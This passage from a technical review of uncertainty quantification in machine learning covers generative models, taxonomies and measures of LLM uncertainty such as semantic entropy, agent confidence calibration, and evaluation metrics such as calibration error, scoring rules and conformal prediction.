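### Deep generative models

Some tasks require a whole image as the answer, such as a map of which parts of a scan belong to a tumour. For these tasks, a probability for each pixel isn't enough. Suppose half of the experts would include all of a doubtful region in the tumour and half would exclude all of it. A network can give every pixel in that region a probability of 50%, but sampling each pixel separately would produce a speckled pattern that no expert would draw.

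A conditional *generative model* instead learns a function $g_\theta(z,x)$ of the scan $x$ and a list of random numbers $z$. Each draw of $z$ produces one complete map, and ten draws might give five maps with the region and five without. He and colleagues compare three types:

- *Variational autoencoders* learn a compact code for the possible variations. They are stable to train but less expressive than the others. The *probabilistic U-Net*, which combines one with a standard network for outlining objects, is an example from image segmentation.
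- *Generative adversarial networks* train a generator against a second network that tries to distinguish its outputs from real ones. They are more expressive, but training may not converge.
- *Diffusion models* start from random noise and remove it step by step. They can represent very complex outputs but need hundreds to thousands of steps.

He et al. present generative models as a way to estimate data uncertainty, but later suggest that the variance of these outputs over draws of $z$ can also measure model uncertainty, much as in a Bayesian network. But with the weights fixed, varying $z$ shows only the range of answers that one trained model has learned. To see how uncertain that range is, one would have to compare several generative models.

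### Does the source tell the user which method to pick?

He and colleagues argue that sorting methods by source of uncertainty helps people choose one, and Fakour and colleagues also expect that knowing the sources may help. He and colleagues recommend Bayesian networks and ensembles for choosing which examples to label, where model uncertainty matters most. For reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from the results of its own actions, they recommend a combined method because the environment can be random and parts of it remain unexplored.

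In He et al.'s medical example, experts may disagree about the objects in an ambiguous scan. He et al. treat this as data uncertainty in the target and recommend a conditional variational autoencoder, which is a sensible choice if doctors want to see the alternative outlines. But medical datasets are often small, so model uncertainty may be large as well. In the 2024 scoping review *Artificial Intelligence Uncertainty Quantification in Radiotherapy Applications*, the median study had training data from only 63 patients.

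The choice of method also depends on what the estimate is for. In that review, detecting failures made up 60% of the reported applications, and only a few studies modelled ambiguity. Someone who wants to send doubtful scans to a doctor needs a score that is high for likely errors, whatever their source. Monte Carlo dropout was the most common method, with 32% of the total, followed by ensembles with 16%. Dropout was also the most common method in the 2022 scoping review *Uncertainty-aware deep learning in healthcare*, where 24 of the 30 studies concerned medical imaging. He and colleagues list dropout under model uncertainty, so someone who started from their description of ambiguous scans would probably not have chosen it. Dropout may be popular more because it is convenient than because it is suitable, but ease of use is a legitimate reason to choose a method, and sorting by source does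 not take it into account.

Forecasting storm surges, the rise in sea level that a hurricane causes, is a harder case because no single source of uncertainty clearly dominates. Surges are rare, so a network has few examples to learn from, which points to model uncertainty. He and colleagues also note that a small change in the wind field or air pressure can change the predicted water level dramatically. That uncertainty lies in the input, and one way to estimate it is to run the same network on many plausible storm tracks. This leaves out uncertainty about the network's weights, which an ensemble could estimate, but an ensemble run on only one track would leave out the uncertainty in the input. He and colleagues emphasise building physical knowledge into the model, a remedy that doesn't belong to any of their three groups.

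Another geoscience example uses deep kernel learning to predict crop yields, mainly because the method's Gaussian process accounts for correlations in the data between nearby places and times.

Knowing the source of uncertainty helps rule out methods that would miss an important part of it, but it rarely determines which method to use. He et al. note that Bayesian networks, ensembles and most data-uncertainty methods can cover the other source with minor changes. A user also has to know which source dominates before applying their scheme, and finding out may require a method that can tell the two apart.

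## Surveys of large language models: more than two kinds of uncertainty

Finding out which source of uncertainty dominates is harder still for a large language model, because it can answer a question with any string of words. The model writes its answer one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step a softmax gives every token in the vocabulary a probability, and the probability of a complete answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product over its $T$ tokens:

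$$p(y\mid x)=p(y_1\mid x)\;p(y_2\mid x,y_1)\;\cdots\;p(y_T\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{T-1})$$

Each factor is the probability of one token, given the prompt and the tokens written so far. In principle, the entropy formulas for classifiers also apply to this distribution. But in *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation*, Baan, Daheim and colleagues (2023) pointed out that the general surveys, including those by Hüllermeier and Waegeman and by Gawlikowski and colleagues, did not discuss generated text. Several surveys have since covered it, and most of them conclude that two kinds of uncertainty are not enough.

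### Why free text strains the older scheme

Many sentences can have the same meaning. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". If a model divides its probability equally among eight such sentences, the entropy over sentences is 3 bits, although all eight give the same answer. Longer sentences are also less probable because their probability is the product of more token probabilities. If every token has a probability of 90%, a two-token answer has a probability of 81% and an eight-token answer 43%.

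Prompts can be ambiguous too. In "the fish is ready to eat", an example from Baan and colleagues, the fish may be about to eat or about to be eaten. The writer of the prompt usually knows which is meant, but the model's input doesn't include that information.

Users of a commercial model rarely know which texts it was trained on, so they can't easily tell whether a question is out of distribution, or whether the relevant fact occurred in the training data once or a thousand times. Lin and colleagues cite a proof by Kalai and Vempala that even a calibrated language model must invent some answers about facts that appear only once in its training data. The larger the share of such facts, the higher the minimum rate of invented answers.

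The standard measure of epistemic uncertainty also needs several plausible settings of the weights, but training a large model several times costs too much. A deployed model has only one setting of the weights. Lin and colleagues note that the mutual-information term is then zero, so all the uncertainty counts as aleatoric in the entropy decomposition, even where the model lacks knowledge.

*Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheaper substitute, which is to train several small sets of extra weights, called LoRA adapters, on top of one fixed model. The members of such an ensemble share nearly all their weights, so they probably share most of their gaps in knowledge too. Even drawing several answers from one model is expensive at scale. The survey cites a cost of $12,000 per million queries for the largest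 models.

### Sources, stages and points of observation

Baan and colleagues start from how people produce text. A person interprets the prompt, decides what to say and puts it into words, and people can differ at each stage. They interpret a prompt differently if it is ambiguous or complex, or if it contains errors. They say different things if the task is open-ended or their views differ, as on whether to keep guns at home. They also choose different synonyms and grammatical constructions, and make mistakes. Three more sources of uncertainty belong to the model: its specification, the estimation of its parameters, and a shift between training and use.

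Baan and colleagues treat reducibility as a separate dimension from the sources in this list, one that depends on what the developer is able and willing to do. For example, human summaries of the same article vary in length. This variation comes from the data, but clearer instructions to the writers reduce it. Uncertainty about the weights comes from the model, but developers can't reduce it if they never represent it.

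Liu and colleagues keep the two older labels, aleatoric and epistemic, and apply them to four dimensions of uncertainty. *Input uncertainty* comes from an unclear prompt, such as "What is the capital of this country?", and is aleatoric. *Parameter uncertainty* comes from gaps in the training data and is epistemic. *Reasoning uncertainty* arises when working out an answer takes several steps, and *prediction uncertainty* is the variation between repeated answers. Both of these can be a mix of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

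Prediction uncertainty overlaps with the other kinds in this list, since unclear prompts, missing knowledge and unstable reasoning all make repeated answers vary. It is also the easiest to measure. Of the 35 entries in the survey's table of methods, 21 address prediction uncertainty alone and only 3 address input uncertainty.

Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, instead ask where randomness can enter the computation:

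$$y=f_{\text{decoding}}\big(P_{\mathcal V}(x,\theta)\big)$$

The input $x$ and the parameters $\theta$ determine the token distributions $P_{\mathcal V}$, and a decoding rule $f_{\text{decoding}}$ turns these into text. All four are sources of uncertainty. Reasoning uncertainty results from these four and builds up from step to step, so this is a cleaner list of causes than that of Liu and colleagues. Decoding differs from the other sources because changing the rule can remove variation in the answers without adding to the model's knowledge. If a model assigns 70% probability to "Paris" and 30% to "Lyon", random sampling produces both answers, while a rule that always takes the most probable token produces only "Paris".

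Other surveys classify methods by how they measure uncertainty. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and Lidard, 2024) distinguishes methods that use token probabilities, methods that prompt the model to state its confidence, methods that compare the meanings of several answers, and methods that examine the model's internal mechanisms. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) arranges similar categories in a sequence according to where uncertainty is measured. It can be measured in the updates made by individual components of the network, in the hidden state that is the sum of these updates, in the token probabilities computed from that state, or in the meanings of the resulting answers.

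Each stage in this sequence is computed from the one before, so it can lose information but can't add any, except through the external rule that decides which answers mean the same thing. A method that uses the hidden state therefore has access to more information than one that uses only the answers. It may still do worse, because a detector for hidden states usually has to learn from labelled examples.

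| Survey | What it divides | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Baan and colleagues | Sources, with reducibility separate | Interpreting, intending and wording; model specification, parameters, shift |
| Liu and colleagues | Parts of the answering process | Input, reasoning, parameters, prediction |
| Shorinwa and colleagues | Methods | Token-level, self-stated, semantic similarity, mechanistic |
| Ou and colleagues | Entry points of randomness | Input, parameters, token distributions, decoding |
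| Liang and colleagues | Points of observation | Component updates, hidden state, token probabilities, meanings |

### Semantic entropy

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced *semantic entropy* in 2023 to deal with the problem of wording. It measures entropy over meanings. Suppose someone asks a model which city hosted the 1904 Summer Olympics. The correct answer is St. Louis.

1. The model answers the question ten times, with random sampling of tokens.
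2. A second model compares the answers in pairs and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. "It was St. Louis" and "St. Louis hosted them" belong together.
3. Suppose six answers mean St. Louis, three mean Chicago and one means Paris. The groups have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.
4. The entropy of these shares is the score:

$$-0.6\log_2 0.6-0.3\log_2 0.3-0.1\log_2 0.1\approx 0.442+0.521+0.332\approx 1.30\text{ bits}$$

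If all ten sentences are worded differently, the entropy over sentences is $\log_2 10\approx 3.32$ bits. Of this, 2.03 bits are the average entropy of the wording within a group, and the rest is the entropy over meanings. The entropy decomposition for ensembles follows from the same chain rule, but its parts are epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

The simplest version counts the sampled answers in each group. Another adds up the model's probabilities for those answers, which requires access to the token probabilities.

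Related methods use a table of similarities between the answers. The *degree* measure is 1 minus the average similarity over all pairs, counting each answer's similarity to itself. The *eigenvalue* measure is a continuous version of the number of groups. If answers have a similarity of 1 within a group and 0 otherwise, ten answers give these scores:

| Sizes of the groups | Semantic entropy (bits) | Degree | Eigenvalue |
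|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8, 1, 1 | 0.92 | 0.34 | 3 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 1.30 | 0.54 | 3 |
| Ten groups of 1 | 3.32 | 0.90 | 10 |

Ou and colleagues compared 21 methods on five models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3 families, using trivia questions, school mathematics and programming tasks. The degree and eigenvalue measures did best overall, although the results depended on the task and on whether the model wrote out its reasoning. Larger models also received lower uncertainty scores, but that alone doesn't show that their scores are better, since a model's consistency can improve more than its accuracy.

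The top row of the table shows the main weakness of all these measures. If the model answers "Chicago" ten times, semantic entropy is zero, just as it would be if it answered "St. Louis" ten times.

Liang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a mathematical question to a very small Qwen model. The sampled answers agree on a wrong result, but the hidden state lies near a direction associated with uncertainty. This is only one example, but broader support comes from work by Ahdritz and coauthors, cited by Lin and colleagues, in which small detectors trained on hidden states could separate inherently unanswerable questions from questions that a larger model could answer. So a model's hidden states can contain some information about missing knowledge that doesn't appear in its answers. However, a model that has learned a common misconception from its training data may have no such internal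 sign.

It is also unclear which kind of uncertainty semantic entropy measures. All ten answers come from the same weights, so their variation would count as aleatoric under the standard decomposition. But people use the score mainly to detect invented answers, which result from missing knowledge. Liu and colleagues classify the method under prediction uncertainty, and Ou and colleagues under decoding and token-level uncertainty, so neither taxonomy settles this.

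Longer texts are also harder to group, because two biographies of the same person rarely imply each other completely. Ten samples may form ten groups even if they disagree only on minor details. Abbasli (2025), in *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models*, found that existing metrics do not capture the semantic and syntactic information in longer texts. Kernel language entropy avoids strict groups by using graded similarities between answers.

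### A chatbot that can ask a follow-up question

Suppose a user asks a chatbot, "What is the capital of Georgia?", and half the people who type this mean the country (capital Tbilisi) and half mean the US state (capital Atlanta). The chatbot can answer either question correctly, but its uncertainty about which answer the user wants is 1 bit. No amount of training data will reduce this uncertainty, because the prompt doesn't specify which Georgia the user means. Liu and colleagues call such uncertainty "inherently aleatoric" because even a perfect model could not resolve it.

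The chatbot can ask, "The country or the US state?" After the reply $c$, the uncertainty is gone:

$$H(Y\mid x)=1\text{ bit},\qquad H(Y\mid x,c)=0$$

The second message changes neither the chatbot's weights nor its knowledge of geography. The uncertainty was irreducible with only the first message but reducible with a second. Hüllermeier and Waegeman's example of overlapping classes is similar, since a second feature separates them, but the chatbot can obtain the extra information itself during the task. If the same model answers emails overnight and has to send a final reply, the full bit of uncertainty remains.

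A method by Hou and coauthors estimates how much a follow-up question would reduce uncertainty. The model writes several possible clarifications of the prompt and answers each clarified version. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Georgia. The model is certain of Atlanta for the state, but for the country it gives Tbilisi 75% and Batumi 25%. If both readings are equally likely, its overall answer is 50% Atlanta, 37.5% Tbilisi and 12.5% Batumi, with an entropy of 1.41 bits. The average entropy after clarification is 0.41 bits, so a follow-up question would remove 1 bit. Looking up the capital would remove the remaining 0.41 bits.

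The calculation is the usual entropy decomposition, but the labels are reversed. In an ensemble, the mutual-information term measures disagreement between members and counts as epistemic uncertainty. Here it measures disagreement between interpretations of the prompt and counts as aleatoric, while the remaining average entropy counts as epistemic. The term's meaning therefore depends on what varies between the predictions.

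Asking the user what they mean isn't always worthwhile. If 95% of users meant the country, the uncertainty would be only 0.29 bits, and most people would probably prefer an immediate answer. The useful distinction for a chatbot is among uncertainty it can remove by asking, uncertainty it can remove by looking something up, and uncertainty it can't remove. This supports Baan and colleagues' view that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on the options available, which is one of several objections to a fixed two-way division.

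### How the source changes which method works

Goloburda, Nakov and Panov (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, tested whether existing scores respond properly to different sources of uncertainty. They built 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question has a single correct answer, one accepts any of several correct answers, and one lacks information needed to answer it. For example, "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War" accepts either faction. A single-answer version could ask which faction supported the king, and an ambiguous version could ask which faction supported "him" in "that war".

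GPT-5 drafted the questions, and human annotators checked every one. The ambiguous questions needed the most work. Of the 592 drafts, they edited 218 and rejected 26, often because GPT-5 had removed too much or too little of the context.

The test covered 16 methods on GPT-4.1 and four open-weight models. It scored each method by its *prediction rejection ratio*, which is based on how the quality of the remaining answers changes as answers are discarded, starting with the most uncertain. A ratio of 1 means the method works as well as discarding all the wrong answers first, and 0 means it works no better than discarding at random. For an ambiguous question, only a request for clarification counted as correct. The table gives averages over the five models for six of the methods.

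| Method | Single answer | Several valid answers | Single answer and ambiguous | All three types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Sequence entropy | 0.587 | 0.425 | 0.439 | 0.426 |
| Eigenvalue measure | 0.580 | 0.420 | 0.427 | 0.392 |
| Degree measure | 0.555 | 0.394 | 0.372 | 0.336 |

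*Semantic density* measures how much of the probability lies on answers close in meaning to the model's main answer. It ranked first of the 16 methods on single-answer questions but only tenth on the full mixture. *Sequence entropy*, which averages the negative log-probabilities of sampled answers regardless of their meaning, was best on the mixture by a tiny margin. The degree and eigenvalue measures, which Ou and colleagues found to perform best, were not the best in any column.

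Uncertainty scores rise when a question has several valid answers. If a model knows four equally good answers to a question, it may give each a probability of 25%, and the entropy is 2 bits although every answer is correct. Ambiguous questions have the opposite effect. The models usually chose one interpretation and answered consistently, so their uncertainty scores were lower than for wrong answers to clear questions. A single threshold can't correct both errors, because the scores are too high in one case and too low in the other.

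The models asked for clarification in at most 3.5% of the ambiguous cases, and three of the five never did. This is weak evidence about chatbots in normal use, because the prompt required a one-sentence answer and its instruction to "provide only the answer" left little room for questions.

The effect of a question having several valid answers also varied between models. All 16 methods did worse on such questions for the two largest models and for Gemma, but 4 improved slightly for the small Llama model and 7 for Qwen. Goloburda and colleagues suggest that smaller models may know only one of the valid answers and repeat it. For GPT-4.1, the score for stated confidence fell from 0.855 on single-answer questions to 0.295 on questions with several answers. GPT-4.1 got only 28 of the 539 single-answer questions wrong, so the higher score is probably imprecise.

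A smaller test of two newer reasoning models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, covered the five methods that need only the text of the answers. All five again did worse when other sources of uncertainty were added. This time, however, stated confidence was the best of the five on the full mixture, scoring 0.542 for GPT-5.4 and 0.422 for GPT-5.6, while no similarity method exceeded 0.385 and 0.277 respectively. Newer models may be better at recognising an unclear question than their repeated answers suggest.

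### Agents and long chains of action

An *agent* is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, such as searching, opening files or sending messages, and reads the result of each step before choosing the next. Lin and colleagues reviewed a core of 120 papers, with two annotators classifying each paper independently. Their taxonomy keeps aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty and adds three sources: unreliable tools and environments, errors that accumulate over the steps, and claims accepted from other agents. They acknowledge that the new sources overlap with the original two categories. A faulty search result is noise when it arrives, but the agent can repeat the search or check another source, much as a chatbot can ask a follow-up question.

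One might hope to calculate the reliability of a whole task from the confidence in each step. For two steps with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and a correlation $\rho$ between their outcomes, the chance that both succeed is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

An agent can be calibrated at every step and still give a miscalibrated forecast for the whole task. If a task has two steps and each succeeds in half of all runs, an agent that reports 50% at each step is perfectly calibrated. Multiplying its reports gives a 25% chance that both steps succeed, but the true chance is 50% if they always succeed or fail together, and zero if one succeeds exactly when the other fails.

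Lin and colleagues therefore propose asking the agent at every step for the probability that it will eventually succeed, and comparing these forecasts with the outcomes, overall and separately for early and late steps. They also compare the forecasts with a baseline that uses only the current step number, because a useful statement of confidence should add information beyond that number.

They tested this on two tasks. In HotpotQA, agents answered 300 questions that require combining facts from several articles, with at most six steps per question. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, agents had up to 50 steps to complete chores in each of 134 games. Qwen3.5-9B played 512 episodes and Llama-3.1-8B played 416. The gaps in the table are the stated probability of success minus the actual success rate, so positive numbers mean overconfidence. The ranking score (AUROC) is the probability that a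 randomly chosen forecast from a successful run is higher than one from a failed run, and random guessing would score 0.5.

| | HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | HotpotQA, Gemini 3.1 Pro | ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.657 | 0.717 | 0.514 | 0.317 |
| Overall calibration error | 0.125 | 0.248 | 0.209 | 0.650 |
| Gap at early steps | −0.096 | +0.245 | −0.117 | +0.301 |
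| Gap at late steps | +0.286 | +0.608 | +0.420 | +0.832 |
| Ranking score, stated confidence | 0.591 | Above 0.495 | 0.533 | 0.293 |
| Ranking score, step number only | 0.562 | 0.495 | 0.755 | 0.768 |

All four agents were overconfident at late steps, although the figure for Gemini is based on only 13 forecasts. The two Qwen models shifted from underconfident to overconfident, which can't be seen from a single overall number. Gemini was more accurate than Qwen on the same questions but worse calibrated.

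Stated confidence ranked runs better than the step number did for Gemini, but the difference for Qwen on HotpotQA was too small to be conclusive. In ALFWorld the step number was clearly better. Successful episodes end early there, so an episode still running at step 45 is probably failing. This may also explain the low score of 0.293. Llama's stated confidence was higher at late steps, where most forecasts come from failing episodes, so pooling all the steps can push the score below 0.5 even if confidence is somewhat informative among episodes at the same step. Comparing episodes within each step would settle this.

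Correcting the forecasts afterwards did not help much. For Llama, it reduced the calibration error to less than 0.001, but only by making the forecast almost constant at the average success rate, so the forecast gave no information about which episodes would fail.

ALFWorld also has a built-in planner that measures the remaining distance to the goal, so one can locate an agent's first mistake. This mistake came about a third of the way through the affected episodes for Qwen and a fifth for Llama. At that step the agents' average stated confidence in their action was 0.86 for Qwen and 0.84 for Llama, so it gave no warning. In about 60% of these episodes the agent later got back to where it had been, but it completed the task in only 10% of them for Qwen and 8% for Llama. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps spent undoing the damage, which means a warning has to come early.

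The step outcomes were correlated, as the formula allows. Multiplying Qwen's success rates for each of the first 20 steps gave a 49% chance of a run without a mistake, but 62% of runs had none.

### Correctness labels that favour some methods

A program determines whether a task in ALFWorld is complete, but someone has to decide whether a free-text answer is correct, and that decision can change which uncertainty method appears best.

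Many studies have judged answers by word-overlap scores such as ROUGE, which compare an answer with a reference. Suppose the reference is "St. Louis" and the model writes, "The 1904 Games took place in St. Louis." The answer contains both reference words, but they are only two of its eight words. Its F-score, which combines the two proportions, is 0.4, so a cutoff of 0.5 marks this correct answer as wrong. Sequence probability also falls with length, from 81% for two tokens to 43% for eight in the example above. The low probability therefore seems to have predicted an error, when both numbers only reflect the length of the sentence. Lin and colleagues cite work by Santilli and coauthors showing that length distorts common evaluations in this way. Goloburda and colleagues guarded against this distortion by checking that their three types of question produced answers of similar length.

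Short reference lists have a similar effect. Baan and colleagues note that most datasets for text generation have only one reference answer per prompt. If the question asks for a desert animal and the only reference is "camel", the correct answer "fennec fox" counts as an error. A method that assigns high uncertainty to unusual answers then gets credit for detecting an error.

Many researchers now use another language model to judge answers. In the study by Goloburda and colleagues, GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator on at least 98% of 150 answers for each type of question. This is encouraging for short factual answers, but Liu and colleagues warn of bias and inconsistency when models judge text more generally. A judge could also favour semantic methods if it resembles the model those methods use to group answers, because both might wrongly treat the same two statements as equivalent.

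According to Liang and colleagues, papers use different criteria, such as exact match and equivalence of meaning, and then compare the results as if they measured the same thing. The scores can also apply to different things. Semantic entropy is calculated for a question, so in the Olympics example it is 1.30 bits whether the model finally answers "St. Louis" or "Paris". A confidence score applies to one answer and could be 60% for St. Louis and 10% for Paris. A test of whether the final answer is correct therefore favours the confidence score, because it takes that answer into account.

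A long text can be partly correct. If a biography contains nineteen true statements and one false one, a strict judge marks it wrong and a lenient one right. Liu and colleagues describe alternatives, including graded labels and comparison with FActScore, a measure of factual accuracy in long texts. These make the label more informative, but one uncertainty score for the whole biography still can't show which of the twenty statements to check.

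## How uncertainty estimates are evaluated, and the gaps the surveys report

Test data don't include the correct uncertainty, even when everyone agrees on the correct answers. Researchers therefore check what they can observe, such as whether stated probabilities match observed frequencies or whether the most uncertain predictions are the wrong ones. Each check covers only part of what people want from an uncertainty estimate.

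### Calibration error

The *expected calibration error* (ECE) measures the average difference between confidence and accuracy. One sorts the $N$ predictions by confidence into $M$ bins, usually of equal width, and computes

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|b_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(b_m)-\mathrm{conf}(b_m)\big|$$

Here $|b_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$, $\mathrm{acc}(b_m)$ is the share of them that are correct, and $\mathrm{conf}(b_m)$ is their average confidence.

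Suppose a network makes 100 predictions. It makes sixty of them with 90% confidence, and 48 of these (80%) are correct. It makes the other forty with 60% confidence, and 26 of these (65%) are correct. The error is

$$0.6\times|0.80-0.90|+0.4\times|0.65-0.60|=0.06+0.02=0.08$$

The network is overconfident in one bin and underconfident in the other. Opposite errors like these can cancel in a wide bin. If a single bin held all 100 predictions, the average confidence would be 78% and the accuracy 74%, so the calibration error would be only 0.04.

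Narrow bins have the reverse problem. They contain few predictions, so chance looks like miscalibration. If a perfectly calibrated network makes ten predictions with 80% confidence, the expected gap between confidence and accuracy is about 0.10. With a thousand predictions it is about 0.01. The result therefore depends on the bins, a fault that Gillis and Trappenberg also point out. Cheng Wang's *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) describes several variants. The adaptive version puts the same number of predictions in each bin, the classwise version checks the probabilities of all classes, not just the top one, and the *maximum calibration error* is the gap in the worst bin, which is 0.10 in the example.

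Changing how predictions are binned by confidence does not help when the failure affects one group of inputs. Suppose a network classifies 100 scans with 90% confidence each, and is correct on 78 of the 80 scans of adults but only 12 of the 20 scans of children. Overall accuracy is 90%, so the calibration error is zero, although the network's confidence is 30 percentage points too high for children.

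### Proper scoring rules

A network can also be well calibrated but uninformative. If 30% of a clinic's patients have a disease, a test that gives every patient a 30% probability has no calibration error, but it doesn't distinguish sick patients from healthy ones. Proper scoring rules, which give the best average score to the true probability, penalise this lack of information as well as miscalibration. The two most common are the logarithmic loss and the *Brier score*, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0).

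The table compares three tests for 100 patients, 30 of whom are ill. Of the 40 patients with a certain symptom, 24 are ill, as are 6 of the other 60. The calibration error is for the predicted probability of illness, and lower values are better in all three columns.

| Predicted probability of illness | Calibration error | Brier score | Logarithmic loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% for everyone | 0 | 0.210 | 0.88 |
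| 60% with the symptom, 10% without | 0 | 0.150 | 0.67 |
| 90% with the symptom, 1% without | 0.174 | 0.191 | 0.97 |

Both scoring rules rank the middle test first. The Brier score ranks the overconfident test ahead of the uninformative one, but the logarithmic loss ranks the overconfident test last.

In *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026) attribute such disagreements to the weight each score implicitly gives to different decisions. Suppose a doctor treats a patient when the probability of illness exceeds a threshold $c$. If missing a disease is four times as harmful as treating a patient unnecessarily, the best threshold is 0.2. If it is nineteen times as harmful, the best threshold is 0.05. Under mild conditions, a proper scoring rule for yes-or-no outcomes equals a weighted average of the doctor's losses over all thresholds.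 The Brier score weights every threshold equally, while the logarithmic loss uses weights proportional to $1/(c(1-c))$, which are very large near 0 and 1.

At a threshold of 0.2, the overconfident and middle tests in the table lead to the same treatments. At 0.05, a doctor using the middle test treats everyone, but one using the overconfident test leaves 60 patients untreated, 6 of them ill. The logarithmic loss gives more weight to such unequal costs. The calibration error cannot be written as an average of this kind with any choice of weights, so a lower calibration error doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions.

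Schneider and colleagues call the weights of the usual scores "pathological" and propose choosing weights that suit plausible decisions. This seems harsh on the Brier score, since equal weights are a reasonable default when nobody knows the costs. Their evidence from practice is mixed. In one case study, a wind farm sells electricity a day ahead and pays a penalty if it produces more or less than it promised. The table shows how closely each metric's ranking of the forecasting models matched their ranking by the operator's payoff, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

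| Metric | Median agreement | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | −0.24 | −0.51 to 0.12 |
| Logarithmic loss | −0.16 | −0.47 to 0.25 |
| Mean squared error | 0.09 | −0.47 to 0.64 |
| New metric for yes-or-no decisions | 0.16 | −0.16 to 0.38 |
| New metric for selecting the best few cases | 0.16 | −0.11 to 0.42 |

The new metrics did best, but an agreement of 0.16 is weak, and both ranges include zero. The results are stronger evidence against relying on the usual metrics than for adopting the new ones.

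### Ranking errors and unfamiliar inputs

For many uses, only the order of the uncertainty scores matters. One is *selective prediction*, in which a network gives no answer for the cases with the highest uncertainty. A risk–coverage curve plots the error rate on the remaining cases against the share of cases answered, and the area under it summarises the result. In the ImageNet benchmark for the software library *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025), an ensemble of three image classifiers was right on 82.2% of the images, compared with 80.7% for a single network. After temperature scaling, which divides the class scores by a constant to correct their confidence, the ensemble's error rate was 8.5% when it classified only the 80% of images with the lowest uncertainty, and 5% when it classified only 68%.

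A method can do well here and still be badly calibrated. Halving every confidence value would leave the order, and therefore the curve, unchanged.

Out-of-distribution detection is also a ranking test. Researchers mix familiar and unfamiliar inputs and measure how often an unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty score than a familiar one. This is a *proxy task*, a task with known answers that stands in for the unknown true uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Preserving QBNNs* (2025) describes Dirty-MNIST as the main community standard for testing both kinds of uncertainty in this way. Networks train on clear and ambiguous handwritten digits. A good aleatoric estimate should be higher for the ambiguous digits, and a good epistemic estimate should be higher for pictures of clothing, which the networks have never seen.

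Pictures of clothing are an easy case. Gawlikowski and colleagues write that the results and the best threshold apply only to the chosen test set, and that a shift in the data can make the threshold useless.

### Five gaps

Gawlikowski and colleagues concluded in 2021 that few safety-critical applications used uncertainty methods in practice, for five reasons:

- Researchers had mostly tested the methods on standard datasets and rarely on real problems such as noisy, low-resolution satellite data.
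- There was no standard protocol, so experimental details differed from paper to paper.
- Measures such as the calibration error describe a whole test set and can't show whether the uncertainty of one prediction is right.
- There was no ground truth for uncertainty.
- The methods gave no explanation of what caused the uncertainty.

He and colleagues share the last concern, calling interpretability an unsolved issue in medical applications and proposing research that combines uncertainty with explanation. They also note, in relation to the first gap, that a model trained on geographical data from one region may not work in another. Their other research directions are mostly new applications, such as language models and scientific simulations, rather than problems of evaluation. The review by Abdar and colleagues is an example of the second gap because it lacks direct comparisons.

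### Real problems and shared protocols

Gawlikowski and colleagues wanted experts in each field to compare several methods and publish their weaknesses, instead of presenting one successful application. Some recent studies do this. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) compares several techniques on optical pulse signals, which clinical and consumer devices record. The case studies by Schneider and colleagues use real economic payoffs from electricity sales, credit approval and lending between individuals. These studies are still separate, each with its own data and tests.

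Researchers have made more progress on shared tools. OpenOOD standardises tests with unfamiliar images, and Google's Uncertainty Baselines, which Gawlikowski and colleagues hoped would become a central platform, provides reference implementations. Torch-Uncertainty and *probly* now each offer many methods in one package with common benchmarks. Researchers can therefore run the same tests on the same networks, at least for standard image tasks. They have not agreed which test should decide whether a method is good, and methods that do well on one test often do badly on another.

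### Why one outcome can't check one probability

A single outcome can prove a predicted probability wrong only if the prediction was exactly 0% or 100%. Suppose a network gives a 70% probability that a scan shows a tumour. Whether or not the scan shows one, the right probability could have been 70%, 30% or 99%.

A scoring rule can score a single prediction. If a model gives an event a 70% probability and the event happens, the Brier score is 0.09, where lower is better. A prediction of 99% would have scored 0.0001, even if 70% was the right probability, because the rule favours the right probability only on average.

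Checking a stated probability requires many comparable cases. Even with 100 predictions at 70%, a perfectly calibrated network will usually get between 61 and 79 right. Someone must also decide which cases are comparable. A patient might be a child, live in a rural area and have been scanned on an old machine, and the network's accuracy may differ across these groups.

The guarantee of conformal prediction holds only on average over all inputs. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) note in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* that the same guarantee for each particular input, which would be much stronger, is typically unattainable without further assumptions.

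One compromise is to guarantee coverage for each group by using a separate calibration set for each, so that children's scans are compared only with other children's scans. The usual counting argument then gives 90% coverage among children, provided new children's scans come from the same source as those in their calibration set. This prevents high coverage among adults from making up for low coverage among children.

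However, each group needs its own calibration data. With fewer than nine calibration examples, the method can guarantee 90% coverage only by returning every possible answer, so a group can't be a single patient. A doctor can learn that prediction sets for children contain the right diagnosis 90% of the time, but not whether the set for a particular child does.

### Images with labels from many people

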